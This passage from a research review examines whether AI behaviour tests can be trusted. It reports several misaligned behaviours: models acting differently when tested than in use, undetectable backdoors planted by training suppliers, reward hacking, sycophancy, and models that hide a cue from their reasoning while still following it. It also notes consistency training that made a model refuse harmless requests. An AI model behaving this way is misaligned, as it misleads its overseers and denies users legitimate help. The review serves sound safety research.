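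The argument depends mostly on its third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion, so the argument is only as worrying as that assumption is plausible. Santos-Grueiro illustrates the argument with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always mark the safe route in tests, but are present only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, and the other takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

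Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. After about 1,500 examples, it chose correctly on every new user prompt. But with reworded announcements, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and neither label in two-thirds of them. A tester who paraphrased the announcement would have noticed a problem. The experiment shows that someone can easily train such a switch on purpose. It is not evidence that ordinary training creates one, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim that a model that passes its tests is probably deceptive.

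### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

A *backdoor* is a hidden condition that changes a model's behaviour and that only the person who planted it can readily trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. A dishonest company could then sell customers a way to get any loan approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the application.

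The first construction uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature, but a program can check it without the key. The backdoored model reverses its decision when the application contains a valid signature and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. To find an input on which the two models differ, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible with any realistic amount of computing. Even after seeing some customers' altered applications, the bank could not create a new one.

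This is an extreme violation of invariance, since a tiny change to any application can reverse the decision, yet the model passes every test the bank can feasibly run. The guarantee assumes that the bank can't look inside the model. For certain simple networks with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that remain hidden from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the standard training method and tampers only with its random numbers. This proof assumes that other mathematical problems are hard to solve.

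*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the earlier result to deeper networks. No test could reliably distinguish the backdoored networks from honestly trained ones, even with unlimited computing power. The construction applies only to networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, and with later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor also causes a different kind of failure. The trainer can find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, so the network is invariant to a change that should matter.

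Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in one of the earlier constructions for simple networks, people without the key can find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than the key does. The backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no special power. They describe other researchers' extension to language models as far from practical, because its cryptography requires a great deal of computation and even the "honest" models must contain deliberately scrambled programs.

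A more common way to plant a backdoor is to add examples with chosen labels to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who uses only those labels can't get the same protection. A defender can learn any secret rule that training can teach the model from labelled examples, using the same method and the same number of examples as the attacker. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker can't install it in the model.

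Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The triggers were lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacked models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 positions using secret weights, both scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This result helps a defender who already has examples that do and don't activate the backdoor, perhaps from an investigation after an attack, but not a tester who has seen only good behaviour. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the randomness of training.

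Someone has to plant each of these backdoors, so they give little reason to suspect an honest developer's model. But because they are possible, no general test of behaviour can be relied on to certify models from an untrusted supplier.

### What would support a stronger claim

If testers can draw pairs at random from real use, the rule of three applies directly to the failure rate in use. An approximate match also helps. If no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the tests. Testing 3,000 pairs without a failure would then limit the rate in the tests to about 0.1%, and the rate in use to about 1%, with 95% confidence.

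*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives each prompt a continuous risk score instead of a pass or fail, to get more information from each test. It then forecasts failures at a scale orders of magnitude larger from how this risk grows with the number of prompts. The forecast depends on that growth continuing. Neither approach covers an attacker who searches for the worst prompt.

**Limiting what the model can detect.** A model can behave differently in tests and in use only if something it receives differs between them. Santos-Grueiro shows that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its behaviour in the two settings can't exceed the information its inputs carry about which setting it is in. By a similar argument, if the best possible detector, given everything the model sees, could tell tests from use only 55% of the time, the probability of any behaviour could differ by at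 most 10 percentage points. However, testers know only how well the detectors they have tried perform, and a 10-point difference in the probability of a catastrophic action is large.

Santos-Grueiro accepts that severe restrictions on how a model can vary could make its behaviour outside the tests identifiable. For example, if a program scores résumés by adding a fixed number of points for each feature, one pair that differs only in the name is enough to measure the effect of that change on every résumé. Nobody has established a comparable restriction for large language models, in which the effect of a name may depend on everything else in the prompt. Requiring similar outputs for similar texts would not work either, because adding the word "not" can correctly reverse an answer.

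Two models that behave identically in tests may differ in their internal activity, so examining that activity can distinguish them. A common tool is a *probe*, a small classifier used to detect some condition from this activity. Srivastava shows how to correct a probe's results for its errors, using the same kind of formula as for an imperfect judge, but the frequency of rare conditions remains difficult to estimate. Suppose a probe detects 95% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the condition never occurs, the probe flags 5% of conversations, and if it occurs in one in a thousand, the probe flags 5.09%. An error of 0.09 percentage points in the estimated false-alarm rate would hide the difference. Measuring the probe's accuracy also requires known examples of the condition.

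Access to the model can also reveal failures too rare for ordinary sampling to find. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activity to guide a search for harmful responses to a given prompt. It then adds up the probabilities that the unguided model assigns to the responses found. If the classifier that labels responses as harmful is right, this sum is a lower bound on the true probability of harm. If the search finds nothing, the lower bound is zero and the true probability is still unknown.

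Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could require a supplier to prove that it followed an agreed training method and generated its random numbers honestly. This would block the backdoors that depend on tampered randomness. But producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the method doesn't suit clients who rely on the supplier to decide how to train the model. The client could instead train the model further, but this is less reliable because the signature-based backdoors can survive it. Even honest training can produce a model that depends on the excluded factor.

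Software outside the model can enforce the requirement. The label checks described earlier can block a forbidden action even if it comes from a backdoor that no test could find. Software can also remove a user's opinion or an applicant's name from the prompt, although the model may infer some of the removed information from the remaining text.

These guarantees depend on the surrounding software and cover only what that software can detect. For example, a program can't reliably detect whether a summary has become more flattering because of who will read it.

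## Does training for invariance produce the intended property?

Software outside a model can't block every unwanted influence, so developers also try to train the model not to respond to such influences. The main method, *consistency training*, takes the model's answer to a prompt without a cue and trains the model to give the same answer when the cue is added. This usually makes models follow the trained cue less, but it has also produced several unwanted results. Some follow from the requirement that the answer stay the same, and others arise because training does not fully achieve that requirement.

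### How consistency training works

The simplest version is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has three steps:

1. Give the model a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and record its answer y.
2. Add a cue, such as "I think the answer is B", to make a wrapped prompt.
3. Train the model to give the answer y to the wrapped prompt.

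Training adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce the loss

−log P_θ(y | wrapped prompt),

which is small when the model is likely to give its original answer despite the cue.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced a second version, activation consistency training (ACT). It compares activations, the numbers a model computes for each token at each layer, and minimises

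average over t and l of ‖h_θ(t, l, wrapped) − h₀(t, l, clean)‖².

h_θ(t, l, wrapped) is the list of activations for token t at layer l, and h₀ is the corresponding list from the fixed original model. The average covers only the final stretch of text that both prompts share, because training on every token was unstable.

Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching activations could help by copying the clean prompt's activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided sycophantic answers 86% of the time, up from 49%. ACT trains a model to produce similar activations without the copying.

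Two later versions match other things. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, match attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. This method is called AttCT. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, match only how often the model shows a chosen behaviour. Their method, RMCT, samples many responses to each prompt and uses reinforcement learning, which makes responses with higher rewards more likely. The reward for each response to the wrapped prompt is

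−(p − p_ref)(T − p),

where p is the rate of the behaviour with the cue, p_ref is the rate without it, and T is 1 if this response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. In the opening example, the model picks B in 70% of responses with the cue and 40% without it. Each B then gets a reward of −0.09 and each other answer gets +0.21. Once the two rates match, every reward is zero.

### The case for it

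The usual alternative is to train on a fixed set of good answers, written by people or by an earlier model. Irpan and colleagues point out that these answers go out of date when the developer changes its guidelines, and that answers from a weaker model can make a newer one worse. When they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy using answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. Accuracy was 89.1% when they used the model's own answers as targets instead.

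The table shows how often each model avoided sycophancy when the user suggested a wrong answer, and its accuracy on the same test without suggestions.

| Model | Sycophancy avoided: before | BCT | ACT | Accuracy: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
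| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The Gemma models improved by about 10 to 15 percentage points, and no model lost more than 2.5 points of accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve, and ACT barely helped it.

Irpan and colleagues also trained models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to carry out a harmful request it would refuse if asked directly. On a set of jailbreaks called ClearHarm, BCT reduced the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT reduced it only to 52.2%. But BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. The share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% on one set of 105 prompts and from 89.5% to 77.9% on another set of 86.

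This side effect is unsurprising. Irpan and colleagues kept only training examples in which the model refused the clean prompt, so a model that refused everything would fit the data well. Developers normally add harmless requests to such training, but Irpan and colleagues left them out to compare the methods in isolation. The jailbreak results gave less support to the argument about outdated answers, because targets from the previous generation of models sometimes worked better than fresh ones.

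### Why the objective favours ignoring the cue

Let p(k) be the probability that the original model gives answer k to the clean prompt, and q(k) the probability that the trained model gives it to the wrapped prompt. The average BCT loss is then

−Σ p(k) log q(k) = −Σ p(k) log p(k) + Σ p(k) log[p(k)/q(k)].

Training can't change the first term on the right. The second term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the cue has no effect. The other methods have the same minimum, because a cue with no effect also leaves the activations, the attention patterns and the rate of the behaviour unchanged. None of these objectives refers to the correct answer, so they also train the model to ignore correct suggestions.

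Gupta and colleagues tested whether models learn this. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with all four methods on the same 1,213 questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. They wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched them. Every method reduced how often the models followed the trained cue to a wrong answer, by between 37% (BCT) and 92% (RMCT), both on Llama.

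They then took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training. They added a cue to each question, naming either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer.

| Model and method | Correct cue: before → after | Wrong cue: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
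| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they had predicted that every method would make the models follow correct cues less, and this happened in every run.

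Whether this is a failure depends on the specification. If cues without evidence are supposed to have no influence, the training worked as intended. Only 239 of the 1,213 training cues (20%) named the correct answer, slightly fewer than random guesses among four options would. Training also could not have removed much *selectivity*, because the models already followed correct cues on these questions only slightly more often than wrong ones.

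The specification is wrong, however, if the developer wants the model to keep using suggestions from people who are likely to know the answer. In 144 of the 239 cases where a training cue named the correct answer, Gemma had answered the clean prompt incorrectly, so BCT trained it to repeat its mistake and reject a valid correction. The experiment did not test users with a known record of being right, so it doesn't show how much weight the trained models would give their suggestions.

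Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT selective by changing its targets. One version used Bayes' rule to shift the model's original answer probabilities towards the user's suggestion, as if the user were right 80% of the time. Another used the answer key to replace wrong targets when the cue was correct, and dropped examples where both the target and the cue were wrong. They counted a method as selective if it reduced the influence of correct cues at most half as much as that of wrong cues. On Gemma, the ratio of the two reductions was 1.26 for ordinary BCT, 1.45 for the Bayesian version and 1.06 for the answer-key version. Both changes mostly weakened the training's effect on all cues.

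This may be because the cues contained no sign of whether they were right. A model could only compare them with its own knowledge of the question, which was often poor. Gupta and colleagues cite more promising work by Wang and colleagues, who used cues that were right half the time and rewarded the model for correct answers whether or not the cue was right. The resulting models kept their performance when the cue was right, although the method trains for accuracy rather than invariance.

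### How much of the response should match?

BCT treats the whole response as the observed outcome. An answer to a clean prompt never mentions the cue, so BCT also discourages responses such as "You suggested B, but the second step is wrong." A model could learn to stop mentioning the cue while continuing to follow it.

Imran and colleagues found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained on one kind of cue and tested on that cue and five others. For questions where adding a cue had switched the model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the response mentioned the cue. BCT made these mentions substantially less common for the trained cue and, on average, for the other five. RMCT did not make them significantly less common for any of the other five, but it did for the trained cue on GPT-OSS-20B.

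Training changes which questions the cue still affects, which weakens the comparison. The cues that still work after training may be ones a model would have mentioned less often anyway. The result is still a concern for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, as OpenAI does when it looks for signs that a model suspects it is being tested.

Choosing a narrower observed outcome avoids most of this problem. RMCT compares only the answers chosen, so the explanation can mention the cue. It also made the models resist the five untrained cues at least as well as BCT did. Its main drawback is the computing power it needs. Imran and colleagues used only 64 training questions for RMCT, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but sampled 256 responses to each of the 64.

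### When the clean answer has the same fault

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to wrapped prompts as it does to clean ones, whether or not those responses are good. Suppose a model flatters the user in 30% of responses to clean prompts and 70% of responses to wrapped ones. Perfect training would reduce the rate on wrapped prompts to 30%. If the two rates were swapped, it would raise the rate on wrapped prompts from 30% to 70%. Irpan and colleagues accept that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, so they removed examples with bad answers to clean prompts from their jailbreak data.

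In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency methods on 108 models they trained to misbehave. The table shows how ACT and BCT changed the rate of each fault, averaged over 20 runs.

| Fault | ACT (points) | BCT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment: broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad examples | −17.2 | −17.5 |
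| Spurious correlations: relying on a misleading pattern in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy: confirming the user's wrong arithmetic | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Sycophancy fell in only two of the 20 ACT runs and seven of the 20 BCT runs, though the BCT result could be due to chance. The other five methods train on outputs the model itself generated and, in most cases, selected, scored or revised. They also increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it.

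Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training preserves faults that stay the same across responses and weakens those that vary. A model that games tests might memorise the expected results in one response and write its own scoring rule in another, so the training doesn't consistently reinforce any one trick. The sycophantic models gave much the same validation and praise every time, so the training reinforced that behaviour.

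As evidence, Africa and Mani compared the training examples generated by 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. By one measure, the two sets differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because it compares two models instead of testing how much one model's behaviour changes with the prompt.

In a control experiment, Africa and Mani trained models on one of the models' own responses to each prompt, without enforcing consistency. Reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points on average, while sycophancy barely changed. Part of the reduction in reward hacking may therefore come from training on self-generated text, but the full cause is still unknown. In a small number of runs with 70-billion-parameter models, consistency training increased reward hacking.

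For BCT and ACT, the sycophancy results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues for a more direct reason. Before consistency training, Africa and Mani's models often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts, while Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary assistants, whose clean answers were usually sound. Africa and Mani's results fit this explanation. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without general instruction training, but the average change in the instruction-trained versions was −0.2 points.

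A developer should measure a model's behaviour on clean prompts before using its answers as targets, and test for other faults afterwards. In Africa and Mani's experiments, scores for complying with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### When the cue moves

Even a well-chosen requirement may hold only for prompts like those used in training. Gupta and colleagues always placed the cue before the question during training, then tested it in four positions. The table shows the percentage reduction in how often the models followed wrong cues. A negative number means the models followed wrong cues more often after training.

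| Model and method | Before the question (as in training) | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95 | 89 | 40 | 18 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92 | 79 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91 | 78 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92 | 92 | 54 | 38 |
| Llama, BCT | 72 | 46 | −15 | −21 |
| Llama, ACT | 93 | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92 | 67 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama, RMCT | 97 | 92 | 75 | 62 |

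ACT and AttCT had almost no effect when the cue came after the options. RMCT held up best on Llama. On Gemma, its advantage came mostly from a new tendency to answer D. It gave that answer on 54% of test questions without a cue, and a model that always answers D will seem unaffected by every cue for A, B or C. With a stricter count that corrects for this tendency, the reductions in the last two cue positions were only 18% and 10%.

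The fault here is in the training data, which covered only one position for the user's opinion, although the requirement that the opinion not change the answer applies wherever it appears. Putting the training cues in all four positions made BCT work on cues at the end of the prompt for both models, though on Llama it halved BCT's effect on cues before the question. Resistance also transferred unevenly to new kinds of cue. On average, Llama followed five untrained cue types 42% of the time both before and after BCT, but 19% of the time after RMCT.

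To see why some cues still worked, Gupta and colleagues examined a *circuit*, a small group of model components that carries the cue to the answer. Some of its attention heads pick up the suggested letter, and others pass on its influence. Resetting these heads to their values for the clean prompt corrected 82% of cue-induced errors in the original Gemma and 84% to 91% in the trained versions. For Llama, it corrected 65% in the original and 60% to 81% in the trained versions. Resetting randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

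The circuit therefore still carries most of the remaining errors. ACT and AttCT mostly changed earlier layers, which suggests that training reduced the signal reaching the circuit without removing the circuit. Keeping the circuit is not necessarily bad, since a model may need the same components to use a correct suggestion. But it helps explain how a cue in a new position can still change the answer.

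Training against one fault can also make another worse. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to stop Gemma-3-27B from producing distressed-sounding responses after a user repeatedly rejected its work. The success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%, apparently because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure when it should have refused. In the same comparison, training on jailbreaks more than halved a measure of sycophancy but left the jailbreak success rate at 51%. These results come from one model, so we can't tell from them how common such side effects are.

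### Hiding the signs of a test

It is difficult to apply consistency training to evaluation awareness, because the signs of a test may run through the whole prompt. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, instead tries to keep the model's internal activity from revealing whether it is in a test. A probe learns to identify the setting from the activity, while the model learns to do its task and make the probe fail. The model minimises

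task loss − α × probe loss,

where α sets how much the second goal counts.

The motivation is a limit on how far behaviour can differ between tests and use. Suppose each action has a harm score between 0 and B, and I is the information that the model's inputs carry about which setting it is in. Then

|average harm in tests − average harm in use| ≤ B√(2I).

The proof builds on the earlier result that a model's behaviour can't reveal more about the setting than its inputs do. The total variation distance between the model's actions in the two settings is therefore at most √(2I), and the difference in average harm is at most B times that distance. This version assumes that tests and real use are equally common, and that an action is equally harmful in both.

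Information is measured in nats here, and certainty about the setting corresponds to 0.69 nats. With B = 1, the limit is 10 percentage points if I is 0.005 nats, but above 0.5 nats it allows any difference. The verdicts of the detector that OpenAI used with GPT-5.2 carry more than 0.5 nats by themselves, so the formula does not limit the difference for traditional tests.

Santos-Grueiro tried the training on one Qwen and one Llama model, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, gradually increasing α. Each experiment used an explicit signal in the prompt instead of real signs of a test.

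| Fault and signal | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing that the Earth is flat when the prompt specifies a flat-Earther | Stopped only at the highest pressure, long after the probe had begun to fail | Stopped at moderate pressure, then returned |
| Writing insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2026 | No effect | Stopped at moderate pressure, then returned |
| Revealing a memorised secret when debug mode is on | Stopped at high pressure, as the probe began to fail | Stopped, returned and stopped again |

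No level of α worked for both models, and raising α sometimes brought a fault back. The evidence is also narrow, because the check for each fault used a fixed prompt and a search for particular strings. This evidence doesn't show that the method would work on the many subtle signs that distinguish real tests from ordinary use.

Even if this training worked perfectly, it might remove information the model needs, such as whether a server is an authorised practice target. Santos-Grueiro accepts that performance could suffer on tasks that legitimately depend on the setting.

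A probe can fail to detect whether a model is being tested even when the model still encodes that information. Suppose one internal feature, u, is randomly +1 or −1, and another, v, equals u in tests and −u in use. Neither feature alone distinguishes tests from use. A simple probe that turns a weighted sum of the two into a probability, trained with the usual loss, will settle on 50% for every input. But the product of u and v is always +1 in tests and −1 in use. Santos-Grueiro's two-layer probe could learn this rule but might miss a more complicated one. The probe and the model also train together, so the probe may fail because the model's activations keep changing.

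Santos-Grueiro therefore claims only that the training makes it harder for a model to behave differently in tests, since training tends to favour simple features, which the probe discourages. The faults that returned in Llama are consistent with the model having found another way to represent the signal. A probe's result also cannot give the value of I in the formula, because a better probe might find more information.
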